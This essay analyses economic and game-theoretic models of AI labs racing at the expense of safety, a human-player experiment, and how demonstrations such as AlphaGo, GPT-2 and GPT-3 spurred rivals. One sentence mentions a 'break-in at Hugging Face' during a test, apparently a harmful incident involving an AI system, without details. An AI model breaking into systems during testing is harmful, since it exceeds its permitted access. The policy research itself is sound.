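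Knowledge of everyone's capability has two opposite effects. Teams that find they are close together cut their precautions drastically, while a leader that finds it is far ahead can take more. Which effect is larger depends on µ and the enmity e. With two teams, an enmity of 0.5 and µ = 1, the risk is 55.6% if each team knows only its own capability and 41.7% if everything is public. Public knowledge remains safer until µ reaches about 1.67. At low µ, most teams that know only their own capability think they are weak and take risks, including leaders that are far enough ahead not to need to. Low enmity helps a leader that knows its margin, because it can then take full precautions with a smaller lead.

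At high µ, the risk is instead greater if everything is public. If teams know only their own capability, the winner is dangerous only if it is weak, and a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too. With n teams, the chance of that falls in proportion to 1/µⁿ. If everything is public, the winner can be dangerous even when it is strong, as long as the second team is close behind, and the chance of that falls only in proportion to 1/µ. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and µ = 10, the risk is about 1.3% if teams know only their own capability and 9.7% if everything is public.

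The abstract of the 2013 report therefore goes too far when it says that the danger increases the more teams know. The body of the report supports only the claim that complete ignorance is always safest, while the order of the other two cases varies. In the abstract of the 2016 journal version, Armstrong and colleagues were more cautious about using any of the results, and said that their practical value depends on whether they "persist in more realistic models".

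### When extra teams make the race safer

Adding teams always raises the risk when no team knows any team's capability, and when every team knows every team's capability. When each team knows only its own, the effect depends on µ. With an enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 18.8% to 44.4% if µ = 2, but lowers it from 4.7% to 4.0% if µ = 4. The risk falls when µ = 4 because only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

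This benefit is small and soon disappears. Each new team also makes all the others less careful, since k rises with n. In the µ = 4 example, the risk is back up to 6.4% with six teams and reaches about 34% with ten.

It also depends entirely on the assumption that losing teams are harmless. If all the teams instead finished their systems at the safety levels they chose, and each system could independently cause a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster with µ = 4 and an enmity of 0.5 would be about 34% for two teams and 90% for five. This calculation unrealistically holds the teams' choices fixed, but those choices would probably get worse. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that teams take fewer precautions when the loser's safety also matters, because part of the benefit of a team's care then goes to its rival. In Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), a catastrophe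 can start at any lab, and total risk rises with the number of labs in the cases calculated. The break-in at Hugging Face happened during a test, before anyone had won the race, so the 2013 assumption looks hard to defend for current systems.

### What the other assumptions support

In the 2013 model, the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck, so that a lead only improves a team's odds, and they recover the 2013 results in the limit where luck disappears. For one set of values (µ = 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9), they find that public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only if a lead of 0.1 gives a team at least about a 65% chance of winning. If luck plays a larger part, public knowledge is safer. Complete ignorance is still at least as safe as private knowledge, as in the 2013 model.

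The prize may also be less one-sided than Armstrong and colleagues supposed. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that the winner of a race would clearly gain a decisive advantage over the losers. If they are right, losing is less bad, which in the model means lower enmity, e. Bova and colleagues show that labs could also lower e by promising to give away part of any enormous profits. If the winner gives away half, and every lab values the causes that receive the money as highly as its own profits, effective enmity is halved. A lower e makes the race less dangerous but doesn't change the reasoning behind the equilibria.

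More of the model depends on the assumption that each team chooses its safety level only once. In an online discussion of the paper, *AI arms race*, a commenter pointed out that a lab may invest much more in safety once its leaders believe that its current work could be catastrophic. Learning about its own progress would then make a lab more careful, which is the opposite of the 2013 result. Repeated choices also let teams see and respond to each other's restraint, as well as to cuts in safety. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) finds that two firms that watch and respond to each other can both hold back in equilibrium if the danger is great enough, and that hidden capabilities make this harder. The case for keeping teams uninformed is therefore much weaker when they can respond to each other.

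Trust also cannot work in the 2013 model as it does in a stag hunt. Each version has only one equilibrium in which all teams follow the same rule, so reassuring a team about its rivals' intentions cannot move it to a safer equilibrium. Trust helps only by lowering e. There is only one such equilibrium partly because teams choose their level of safety on a continuous scale. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) instead gave two states a choice between racing and pausing, and found conditions under which mutual racing and mutual pausing are both stable.

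The model assumes that any increase in safety slows a team down, which believers in a race to the top deny. If more safety always made teams faster, there would be no race to the bottom. A weaker claim is that some safety work doesn't slow teams down, perhaps because a more reliable system is also easier to develop. If teams could reach 30% of full safety without losing speed, every team would do so and the risk could never exceed 70%, whereas in the original model it approaches 100% as µ approaches 0. Competition would still erode any safety beyond that 30%. Fixing the faults that users notice every day probably doesn't slow a team down, while precautions against rare catastrophes are more likely to.

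Finally, all teams in the model have the same enmity towards one another. If two teams have different levels of enmity and all capabilities are public, the same calculation shows that only the runner-up's enmity affects the leader's safety. With a margin of 0.4, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4 if the runner-up's enmity is 1, and 0.8 if it is 0.5. A conscientious leader may therefore take large risks because the team behind it is desperate to win, and efforts to build trust would help most if they reached that team.

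### Merging, trust and secrecy

Armstrong and colleagues drew advice from the model. They thought the most useful way to reduce the number of teams was to encourage groups to merge. To reduce enmity, they suggested building trust between nations and groups, sharing discoveries, starting joint projects and agreeing on common aims. Better coordination might also allow teams to agree on a safer outcome than the equilibrium. They also wanted to steer research towards approaches in which taking risks brings little advantage, although they conceded that µ depends largely on the technology and that people can do little to change it.

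Merging teams has the clearest support. In the worked example with an enmity of 1 and public capabilities, going from five teams to two lowers the risk from 67.2% to 41.7%. Another commenter on *AI arms race* concluded that we should hope for a monopoly, but the model omits most of a monopoly's problems. In the model, a team without rivals would gain nothing from speed, and would take full precautions because it would suffer all the harm from a disaster. A real monopolist would suffer only part of that harm, and its customers would have no other supplier.

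The advice to share discoveries carries a risk. Sharing may reduce enmity, but it also brings the teams' capabilities closer together, and in the public version of the model the leader's safety level falls to zero as its margin disappears. Gan reaches the opposite conclusion about full sharing, arguing that if every lab publishes its capability findings at once, none can get ahead and the race ends. Partial sharing could leave labs close together and still racing, which is the worst position in the 2013 model.

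Armstrong and colleagues' advice on secrecy conflicts with their advice on trust. They suggest that teams share more about their capabilities when µ and enmity are both low, and keep what they know secret when either is higher. But trust is most needed when enmity is high, and they warn in a footnote that secrecy can interfere with building trust and so make agreements harder to reach.

In the worked example with two teams, µ = 2 and an enmity of 1, keeping capabilities private instead of public lowers the risk from 41.7% to 33.3%. If openness reduced enmity from 1 to about 0.76, the risk with public capabilities would also be 33.3%, and any further reduction would make openness the better policy. This reduction seems modest, but the model doesn't link what teams know about one another to how they feel about one another, so it can't be used to predict whether openness would achieve it.

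## Later race models, and an experiment with human players

In the 2013 model, each team chooses its safety level once, the team with the highest score always wins, and only the winner can cause a disaster. Later authors relaxed these assumptions, and their results varied more. Some found that competitors may hold back without any agreement, and some found that progress in safety research can make them hurry.

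### Many rounds and a personal setback

Han and colleagues model a race of W rounds between two developers, each of which works either safely or unsafely in each round. Safe work costs c and proceeds at speed 1. Unsafe work costs nothing and proceeds at a higher speed, s, so a developer that always works unsafely finishes in W/s rounds. The developers share a modest benefit, b, in each round, and whoever finishes first wins a much larger prize, B. A developer loses everything with probability p if it has always worked unsafely, and with probability p/2 if it has done so half the time. A developer may also be caught working unsafely, in which case it earns nothing that round.

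The developers belong to a simulated population of 100 and tend to copy whoever earns more, rather than calculating an equilibrium. Some always work safely, some never do, and others start safely and then copy their rival's last move.

In a short race, the prize matters far more than anything earned along the way. Two safe developers each earn an average of B/(2W) per round. Two unsafe developers each earn s(1 − p) times as much on average, because they finish sooner but may lose everything. Two safe developers therefore earn more than two unsafe ones if p is above 1 − 1/s.

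Whether a strategy spreads depends on how well it does against both safe and unsafe rivals. A safe developer earns B/(2W) per round against a safe rival and almost nothing against an unsafe one. An unsafe developer earns (1 − p)sB/W against a safe rival and half of that against an unsafe one. When safe and unsafe rivals are equally common, safe developers earn more on average only if p is above 1 − 1/(3s).

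If unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast as safe work, the two thresholds are 33% and 78%. When the risk of a setback is above 78%, developers work safely without a rule. Between 33% and 78%, they would all earn more if they all worked safely, but they end up working unsafely, so a rule that enforced safety would help them. Below 33%, Han and colleagues conclude that such a rule would only slow down useful innovation.

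That last conclusion depends on how Han and colleagues count the benefits. They average earnings per round, so finishing sooner counts as earning more, as if the developers could start another equally valuable race straight away. If the developers can win the prize only once and don't mind waiting for it, two unsafe developers can expect (1 − p)B/2 each and two safe ones B/2, so safe work is better for them at any level of risk. Han and colleagues also count only the developers' welfare and leave out harm to the public. They get the same results when a setback hurts the other developers in the race.

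In a very long race, the income from each round matters more than the prize, and developers can be more careful than is good for them. Suppose b is 4, c is 1, s is 1.5, the risk of a setback is 20%, and unsafe work has a 50% chance of exposure in each round. Developers then earn 1.2 each per round if both work unsafely, and 1 if both work safely. Yet each developer earns more by working safely, whatever its rival does (1 rather than 0.96 if the rival is safe, and 1.8 rather than 1.2 if it isn't). In such cases Han and colleagues would encourage risk-taking, which again makes sense only if nobody outside the race gets hurt.

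In their model, any developer can end up competing with any other. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) placed the same developers in networks where each competes only with its neighbours. Arranging them in a regular grid made almost no difference. Unsafe work became much rarer in networks where a few developers have many connections and most have few, and the authors suggest that regulators could influence everyone by concentrating on the well-connected minority. But the simulations used populations of 100 to about 1,000 developers. There are only a handful of leading AI labs, and most of them compete directly with all the others, so the original model probably describes them better.

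### When public knowledge helps, and when the laggard gambles

Emery-Xu and colleagues added luck to the 2013 model and found that public knowledge of capabilities was the greater danger only in what they call highly decisive races, where a small lead greatly improves the odds of winning. They expect a race to be decisive when the new technology builds on an existing one, and less so when developers have to search through many ideas to find one that works. Labs that mostly scale up a known method are closer to the first case, so the 2013 warning about openness may still apply to them.

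Secrecy can also be dangerous, because a developer that overestimates its rival may take risks to beat someone who is barely competing. Public knowledge would correct the mistake. Emery-Xu and colleagues give the example of the American atomic bomb project, which went ahead despite safety worries partly because the government didn't know how far Germany had got. Einstein later wrote that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that the Germans would fail.

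In that model each state makes a single choice. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), models two states that decide in every period whether to deploy a risky technology or wait until they understand it better. A state can also deploy a weaker version that it already understands. The more capable version offers a better chance of winning but carries a higher risk of a disaster that would hurt both states.

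If the state that is behind is far behind, or could live with the leader's victory, it doesn't use the risky technology unless it catches up. If its enmity towards the leader is high and the gap is small enough for a gamble to succeed, it cuts corners, and the leader may take greater risks in response. Stafford and colleagues compare this to the end of a running race, where runners who are level have a fair chance without cheating and those far behind give up, but a runner who is slightly behind may be able to win only by cutting a corner.

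The danger therefore falls when a capable and hostile laggard catches up. In the 2013 model with public capabilities, an even race is the most dangerous, because the leader chooses a lower level of safety as its lead shrinks. The two models have opposite implications for a policy of keeping a hostile rival just behind, largely because a state that has caught up can wait and learn more before it deploys anything, whereas a team in the 2013 model has to choose its safety level at once.

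*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a pact between the leader and the laggard in a technology race. The laggard gives up one kind of technology, and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The paper finds that such a pact can sometimes hold without outside enforcement, because both sides lose if it ends.

### Three racing labs and a common rule

These models show which way a change pushes developers but not how much time is at stake. The economist Li Gan tried to quantify it. Gan models three labs in a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate the engineering of machine learning and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab spends 5% of its computing power on safety research and decides how to divide the rest between making its models more capable and serving customers. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the future profits of all three.

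Safety knowledge builds up month by month, so a slower lab reaches each level of capability with more of it. But it also spends longer at each level, and even a model that nobody is improving can be dangerous. Slowing down is worthwhile only if the extra knowledge reduces risk by more than the extra time adds. If labs learned nothing from safety research, neither racing labs nor labs under a common rule would slow down.

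| | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of the takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three labs, with a prize that doesn't depend on speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule for all labs | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The common rule in the third row earns the three labs the most in total. It nearly stops capability research, with 0.06% of a lab's computing power going to it, although that share provides more computing each year because the total doubles every six months. Gan leaves out the gains to customers and the public's losses in a catastrophe, so this rule isn't necessarily the best one for society.

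Racing labs move faster than they would under the common rule for two reasons. Gan separates these by calculating how much a month's delay must reduce the danger before a lab accepts it. He measures the danger as cumulative hazard, the sum of the monthly rates of catastrophe. Under the common rule, waiting only delays the labs' profits, so a reduction of 0.25 percentage points is enough. A lab that decides alone controls only its own third of the hazard, so the reduction across the industry would have to be three times as large, 0.75 points, before the lab would wait. A lab that waits alone also falls behind in the contest for a commercial prize, which adds 7.5 points to the reduction required. A racing lab therefore accepts a month's delay only if the reduction is at least about 8.3 points.

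The contest looks like the much larger cause, but its share depends on which cause is removed first. If the prize stops depending on speed, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the reduction achieved under the common rule. If each lab must first count all the hazard its own research creates, the probability falls to 33%, and removing the contest afterwards accounts for only 39% of the total reduction. The two causes amplify each other, because a lab that ignores most of the danger will risk more for the same prize. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65% of the reduction.

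Gan acknowledges that his inputs are illustrative. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project's forecasters, not from measurements of any lab. With a 25% probability of catastrophe at full speed, the contest's average share falls to 44%. Gan also assumes that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research, and sets the contest's strength to produce that figure. The contest's large share of the 8.3 points therefore follows mostly from this assumption. The gap between 18 and 69 months does not depend on how Gan divides the blame, but it depends on how quickly safety research reduces the danger, which nobody knows.

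Restraint by one lab reduces the risk much less than a rule for all three. If one lab cuts its capability research to 0.06%, its two rivals cut theirs only from 50% to 35%, and the probability of catastrophe falls to 57%. This drop is 27% of the reduction under the common rule. The rivals slow down a little because the race is less close without the third lab. If the prize were smaller relative to the rest of their business, they would speed up when one lab held back slightly.

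Publishing all capability findings immediately would end the contest and solve the problem of ignored hazard, because each lab's research would then move every lab forward and each would have to consider the whole danger. In the model, the labs slow to the pace of the common rule. Gan lists several ways reality would fall short of this. Labs that published with a delay would have a head start until publication, and labs could keep some research private. Foreign rivals could also use the published findings.

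In Gan's model, two racing labs would spend 11% on capability research, with a 53% probability of catastrophe, while four would spend the maximum of 95%, with a probability of 81%. Each extra lab brings its own computing power. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, instead divide a fixed amount of resources among the firms, each of which splits its share between speed and safety. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. In their model, with more firms, a larger share of the total goes to speed, and AGI is more likely to end in disaster if it arrives. Above a critical number of firms, they race even though they would on average be better off if nobody reached AGI. Both results favour fewer labs, as the 2013 model does.

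### How two firms can hold back without a rule

In Gan's model, each lab chooses one research share and keeps it for the whole takeoff period, so it cannot reward a rival's restraint or respond to a breach. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms watch each other and can change speed at any moment, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety advances at a fixed rate, slower than a firm at full speed. There is danger only while the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety. During that time, a disaster can happen at any moment and end both firms' profits, and it becomes more likely as the gap widens.

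Suppose, with invented numbers, that both firms' profits grow by 10% a year if they develop at full speed, and that safety advances at 60% of that speed. If both firms keep pace with safety, their profits grow by 6% a year without any danger. Racing therefore adds 4 percentage points to their annual profit growth, and restraint is better for the two together only if racing would bring a risk of disaster of more than about 4% a year. They would knowingly run a 3% risk every year, because they count only their own profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms that also cared about the losses to society would find restraint easier to sustain.

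When the risk is high enough, both firms hold back without an agreement. If one speeds up, the other sees it and immediately does the same, so the first gains almost no lead and both are in more danger. At intermediate levels of risk, mutual racing and mutual restraint are both equilibria, and the outcome depends on what the firms expect of each other, as in a stag hunt. Racing is the sole equilibrium only when the risk is low.

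This restraint depends on each firm seeing what its rival does. Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that keep new capabilities hidden until they deploy them. A firm can then build a lead before its rival notices, and the longer the delay, the more tempting this is. Openness helps these firms because they can respond to a close rival by staying where they are, whereas the 2013 teams could only take more risk.

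### Safety gains spent on speed

Better safety research reduces the danger less than expected if developers use it to go faster. Stafford and colleagues call this risk compensation, and find that it can even increase the danger. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a state can use a weak version of a technology with a 1% risk of disaster or a powerful version with a 20% risk, and chooses the weak one. If research halves the risk of the powerful version, the state may switch to it, raising the actual risk from 1% to 10%. More research would eventually bring the risk below 1%, so the harm comes from research that makes the powerful version safe enough to tempt the state but still riskier than the weak one.

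In Gan's model, labs respond to more productive safety research by doing more capability research, which cancels part of the reduction in risk. A 25% increase in the productivity of safety research would lower the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 63% if the labs kept the same pace. But they raise their capability research from 50% to 61%, so the probability falls only to 66%. In the cases Gan tried with more productive safety research, this response cancelled between 26% and 34% of the improvement. The remaining gain is still clear, so the result is a reason to expect less from safety research but doesn't justify doing less of it.

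Fudenberg and Koh find the opposite effect. Faster progress on safety makes it easier for firms in their model to hold back, because a firm that keeps pace with safety gives up less speed. However, even safety progress close to full speed doesn't rule out the equilibrium in which both firms race. The firms don't choose between a safe and a risky product, and their safety work takes nothing away from capability research, so the model leaves out some of the temptation that Stafford and colleagues describe.

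Gan applies his results to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits that six companies signed in September 2026. The accord lets each lab choose its own speed, so in the model a lab gains as much from speeding up as it did before. Audits could still make labs do more safety research. If all three labs in the model raised the share of computing power they use for safety research from 5% to 25%, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 53.6%, even though they would move all their remaining computing power into capability research. Adding a common rule on speed would lower the probability to 4.1%. Gan thinks that turning the accord's controls into law would not slow the race either, because labs would still choose their own speed.

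The 53.6% is hard to interpret. Labs in Gan's model earn nothing from customers, so they stop serving them entirely to go faster. Real labs need income from customers to pay for computing power. The model also doesn't cover how well the audits would work, or whether an auditor's warning might make a lab delay a release.

### What happened when people played the race

Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han, a co-author of the 2019 model, had people play a similar game for *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited participants online and paired them, and each player acted as a company developing a technology. In every round, each player chose between safe work, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe work, which moved them one and a half steps. Players earned 1 point each in a round if both worked safely and 2 each if both worked unsafely.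 If only one worked unsafely, that player earned 2.4 points and the other 0.6.

From the fifth round on, the game had a 20% chance of ending after each round. The player ahead at the end won 100 points, and players who tied split them. But anyone who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had worked unsafely, multiplied by 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game.

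Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main predictions in advance. They expected players to be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and each player's general attitude to risk, measured with a choice of gambles, to predict unsafe choices. Neither prediction held, and there was practically no difference between the two versions.

The rules may partly explain this. In a nine-round game against a rival who always works safely, a single unsafe move wins the whole prize instead of half. The move carries only a 10% risk of a setback in the 90% version and about 7% in the 60% version, so an occasional unsafe move was worth the risk in both.

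They later added a version with a maximum risk of 10%. Their regressions and discussion indicate that players worked unsafely more often in this version, although one figure caption gives the opposite result. In an average game of this version, two players who always worked unsafely could expect about 61 points each, compared with 59 for two who always worked safely. Unsafe work was thus slightly better for both players, much as in the cases where Han and colleagues thought safety rules would do harm.

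After the predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. The clearest was that players responded to their rival's last move. In the most detailed analysis, when a player had just worked safely, the odds of switching to unsafe work were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just worked unsafely. In their preregistered analysis, the effect was weaker, about 1.3 times, and just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.057).

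The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just worked safely, those who were further behind were more likely to choose unsafe work next, but this result is only just significant (p = 0.048), and it is no longer significant if the analysis leaves out what players did in the first round. For players who had just worked unsafely against a safe rival, the estimated effect is slightly in the opposite direction. With so many possible combinations of moves and positions, a pattern found after the fact could easily be due to chance, so a new experiment would have to confirm it.

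The experiment also cannot show that competition made anyone less careful, because every player had a rival. Testing that would require a version in which people developed the technology alone. The setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, so the game didn't test how people treat a danger they share with others. Players could see their rival's last move and position exactly, whereas a lab usually has to guess how thoroughly its rivals are testing.

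Companies may also behave very differently from individuals in an online game. A lab's decisions pass through managers, lawyers and investors, who may correct a hasty reaction to a rival or may push for one. The game can at best show that people naturally match a rival's unsafe move even when they could lose everything by doing so. That makes it more plausible that labs respond to each other as Fudenberg and Koh assume, but it doesn't measure how strongly they respond. Experiments with teams, or with people who make release decisions at AI companies, would be better evidence.

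## Whether public demonstrations before ChatGPT sped up competition

AI labs learn how advanced their rivals are mostly from what those rivals choose to show. In the years before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, DeepMind and OpenAI demonstrated several systems that were far better than anything the public had seen. Each demonstration may have led other companies or governments to compete harder.

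A demonstration can help a rival in three ways. It can prove that a result is possible, so rivals no longer risk spending years on an idea that doesn't work. It can reveal something about the method, especially if the lab also publishes a paper or code. And it can persuade managers, investors or governments to fund a similar project. A single demonstration may do only one of these. For example, a televised game can persuade a government to fund similar work without teaching its engineers anything about the method.

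### AlphaGo and China's plan for AI

AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol in March 2016 and the world's top player, Ke Jie of China, in May 2017. On 20 July 2017 China's State Council, the country's cabinet, issued its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan (translated in DigiChina's *Full Translation*, 2017). The South China Morning Post's *'Made in China 2025'* calls Ke Jie's defeat a "Sputnik-like moment" that spurred the Chinese state to try to catch up.

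The best evidence for this is second-hand. Quartz repeats a New York Times report in which two unnamed professors who had advised China on AI said that the Go defeats played a role in the plan. The professors were in a position to know, but "a role" is vague. The plan covered nearly every field, from voice recognition to Arctic exploration and military security, and a government would probably need more than two months to draft something that broad. The 2016 match is therefore more likely to have influenced it than the defeat of Ke Jie.

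China also had other reasons to act. The Diplomat (2018) points out that private companies were working on AI before the government offered much support. DigiChina's *China’s Plan to ‘Lead’ in AI* (2017) reports that by the time the plan appeared, AI conferences were common in the leading Chinese cities and every mid-sized technology company seemed to want to show off a self-driving car. Chinese officials were also following other governments. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Deciphering China’s AI Dream* cites evidence that they used American AI strategy in particular as a reference point.

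AlphaGo may therefore have made it easier to win support for a plan that China would have adopted in some form anyway. If it had an effect, it was as a reason to spend money, since a Go program offers little technical help with building something like an Arctic robot.

### GPT-2 and its imitators

OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the company said it was withholding the full model for fear of misuse. It then released larger and larger versions over nine months to study the risks of each before releasing the next. The full model had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training.

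At least two groups of students reproduced the full version of GPT-2 before OpenAI released it in November. Connor Leahy, at the Technical University of Munich, trained his in about a week, on hardware that he notes in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* was more powerful than OpenAI's. He intended to publish it but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. His copy was identical to the original in most technical details but significantly worse, as he admitted in an *Addendum*. A Brown University group published its version about six months after OpenAI's announcement. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues argued that OpenAI's strategy depended on the model being hard to replicate, and they wanted to show that it wasn't.

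These students were making a point about secrecy and had no product to sell, so their copies are poor evidence of a race. Releases by companies and research institutes are better evidence. When OpenAI released the full model, it acknowledged that others had released larger ones since August. The software company Salesforce was among those that had published their own language models.

Some of these organisations also copied OpenAI's caution. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) reports that the developers of a similar model called Grover released it in stages, and that Hugging Face decided not to release some of its internal models. Most of the report's authors worked at OpenAI and had an interest in showing that others followed its example. Still, GPT-2 seems to have encouraged rivals to build similar models without making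 them careless.

### What worried Microsoft in June 2019

The email *Thoughts on OpenAI* (Scott, 2019) is a rare record of what executives thought about a rival's progress. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, sent it to chief executive Satya Nadella and co-founder Bill Gates on 12 June 2019. It became public in April 2024 through the US Justice Department's antitrust case against Google, and Quartz describes it as heavily redacted.

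Scott wrote that he had been mistaken to be "highly dismissive" while OpenAI, DeepMind and Google Brain competed over the "most impressive game-playing stunt". He began to take them more seriously when they used the same infrastructure to build language models that Microsoft "couldn't easily replicate". After examining the gaps between Google and Microsoft in training models, he "got very, very worried".

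Scott's main example was BERT, a language model that Google had published in 2018. Microsoft had "the template for the model" but needed about six months to train its own version because its computing infrastructure wasn't good enough. Google had had BERT for at least six months before Microsoft started, so it had a year to put the model into products and work on larger ones. Scott saw the results in Google Search, which had jumped by 10 percentage points on a measure of question answering that Microsoft tracked, and in Gmail's auto-complete, which was getting "scarily good". He concluded that Microsoft was "multiple years behind the competition in terms of ML [machine learning] scale".

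Nadella replied the same day that the email explained "why I want us to do this", and copied in Microsoft's chief financial officer. The following month Microsoft announced a $1 billion investment in OpenAI. Confino (2024) wrote in Fortune that the exchange would "ultimately kick-start" the company's investment in AI. Nadella's wording suggests that he already wanted the deal, in which case Scott's fears helped to justify it but didn't start it.

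The email is good evidence that fear of falling behind a rival can lead a company to invest a great deal of money, but weaker evidence about the effect of demonstrations. Scott had been unimpressed by game-playing systems like AlphaGo, which supposedly alarmed the Chinese government, and the legible parts of the email don't mention GPT-2. He was worried because his own engineers had struggled to copy BERT, a model Google had published, and because Google's products were improving. Google could have kept the BERT paper secret, but Microsoft would almost certainly have noticed the improvements to Google's search engine anyway.

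### GPT-3 and the models that followed

GPT-3, which OpenAI described in a paper in May 2020, had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. OpenAI kept the model on its own servers and let approved users send it text. In *Artefacts of Intelligence*, an Oxford thesis on how AI researchers share their work, Shevlane reports that some researchers who worried about risk thought the paper was more dangerous than the model, because it showed how much a lab could gain just by using far more data and computing power. People at OpenAI had discussed this danger and delayed the paper for some months. A senior member of staff found the wait nerve-racking because another lab might have published first.

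Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* gives the most detailed account of what rivals did next. Ben Cottier researched it mostly between April and August 2022 and studied nine models, including GPT-3. Seven met his definition of a "GPT-3-like" model, which requires a design similar to GPT-3's and at least 10²³ arithmetic operations in training. The other two were clearly less capable, but he included them for other reasons. He also consulted about 30 experts, about 17 of whom had worked on large language models.

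| Event | Time since GPT-3's publication |
|---|---|
| DeepMind finishes training Gopher, a better model | 7 months (December 2020) |
| The South Korean company Naver announces HyperClova, the first similar model to become public | 12 months (May 2021) |
| DeepMind publishes its paper on Gopher | 19 months (December 2021) |
| Meta releases OPT-175B, the first successful attempt to replicate GPT-3 | 23 months (May 2022) |

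For most of 2021, outsiders would have thought DeepMind was further behind OpenAI than it was. Other organisations that announced comparable models before May 2022 included Google, Baidu and the Israeli company AI21 Labs. Most of them changed the design or made the model larger instead of copying GPT-3 exactly.

Cottier found that organisations differed in what they had lacked. Google and DeepMind already had the engineers, data and computing power, but not the insight that models like GPT-3 would be so useful and would improve so predictably as they were made larger. For these two labs, OpenAI's most important disclosure was that the approach worked.

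Published details were more useful to weaker organisations. EleutherAI, a volunteer research group that tried to replicate GPT-3, adopted the training settings OpenAI had published, which Cottier estimates saved it about a month. He thinks publishing all such settings saves a copier about 8% of the computing power it would otherwise need. EleutherAI still failed to match GPT-3 because it couldn't get enough computing power. Cottier was 85% confident that every publicly known comparable model had involved a company that specialised in machine learning and had more than $10 million.

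Cottier ranks publicity about GPT-3's abilities first among the factors that sped up other projects. OpenAI had deliberately made the GPT-3 paper dull, and for about six weeks few people searched for the model on Google. Interest rose sharply in mid-July 2020, when early users showed on Twitter that it could write working software. Anyone who controlled a budget could understand these examples without reading the paper. But Cottier is very unsure whether the excitement changed decisions at the leading labs, whose researchers would already have known about the paper.

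### DALL-E and Stable Diffusion

There is much less evidence about image models. OpenAI announced DALL-E, which draws pictures from written descriptions, in January 2021. Google presented a similar system, Imagen, in May 2022, and Stability AI followed with Stable Diffusion that August. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), Stability AI at first offered its model only through a hosted service, but somebody leaked the weights (the trained model itself) 12 days later.

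Stable Diffusion used a different method from DALL-E. DALL-E generated an image piece by piece, much as a language model generates text, while Stable Diffusion started from random noise and gradually removed it. But Stable Diffusion's developers used CLIP, a model for matching pictures to text that OpenAI had published alongside DALL-E. DALL-E could still have shown investors that such a product was worth paying for, but no equivalent of the Microsoft email confirms this. Cottier lists DALL-E as a good subject for further study.

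### Whether the same models would have come anyway

The fact that other models came after GPT-3 doesn't prove that GPT-3 caused them. Computing power was getting cheaper, and researchers were publishing better methods and tools. Cottier estimates that the final training run of GPT-3 cost about $12 million, while Meta's equivalent two years later cost about $1.7 million. Much of the saving came from newer chips, which could be up to six times as efficient. Some organisations might have built a large language model in 2022 simply because they could now afford to.

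Cottier doesn't think that independent discovery contributed significantly to the spread of these models. His best guess is that, if OpenAI hadn't published its results, it would have been about six months before anyone else either developed a model as capable as GPT-3 or discovered the relationship between model size and performance. His 90% confidence interval runs from 1 to 18 months, so publication may have brought rivals' work forward by anywhere from a month to a year and a half.

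The six-month estimate is also less certain than it looks. Cottier first estimated how much earlier GPT-3 had arrived than experts would have expected. Extending past trends in computing power gave 25 months, accounting for how some projects always run well ahead of the trend gave 2, and an offhand remark by one researcher gave 12. He averaged these to 11 months, giving most weight to the lowest figure, then cut the result to six based on what experts had told him. One of them, a former Google engineer, had found GPT-3 impressive but not surprising. Another researcher could reasonably get three months or fifteen from the same material.

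Records of when each lab approved its project would be much better evidence. If a lab committed the money before May 2020, GPT-3's publication can't have been the reason. DeepMind seems to be a mixed case. Geoffrey Irving, a researcher there, told Cottier that colleagues had started scaling up language models soon after he joined in October 2019, but that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push". If that push saved six months, DeepMind would have finished Gopher in mid-2021 without it, and publication would have sped up work that had already begun.

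Falling costs explain Google's behaviour poorly. If cost had been the main obstacle, the richest labs should have built these models first, and poorer ones should have followed as prices fell. Google could have paid for a model of GPT-3's size before OpenAI did, but no such model from Google is known from that time. Falling costs better explain Meta's replication and BLOOM, a 2022 open model for which French research agencies provided about €3 million worth of computing power.

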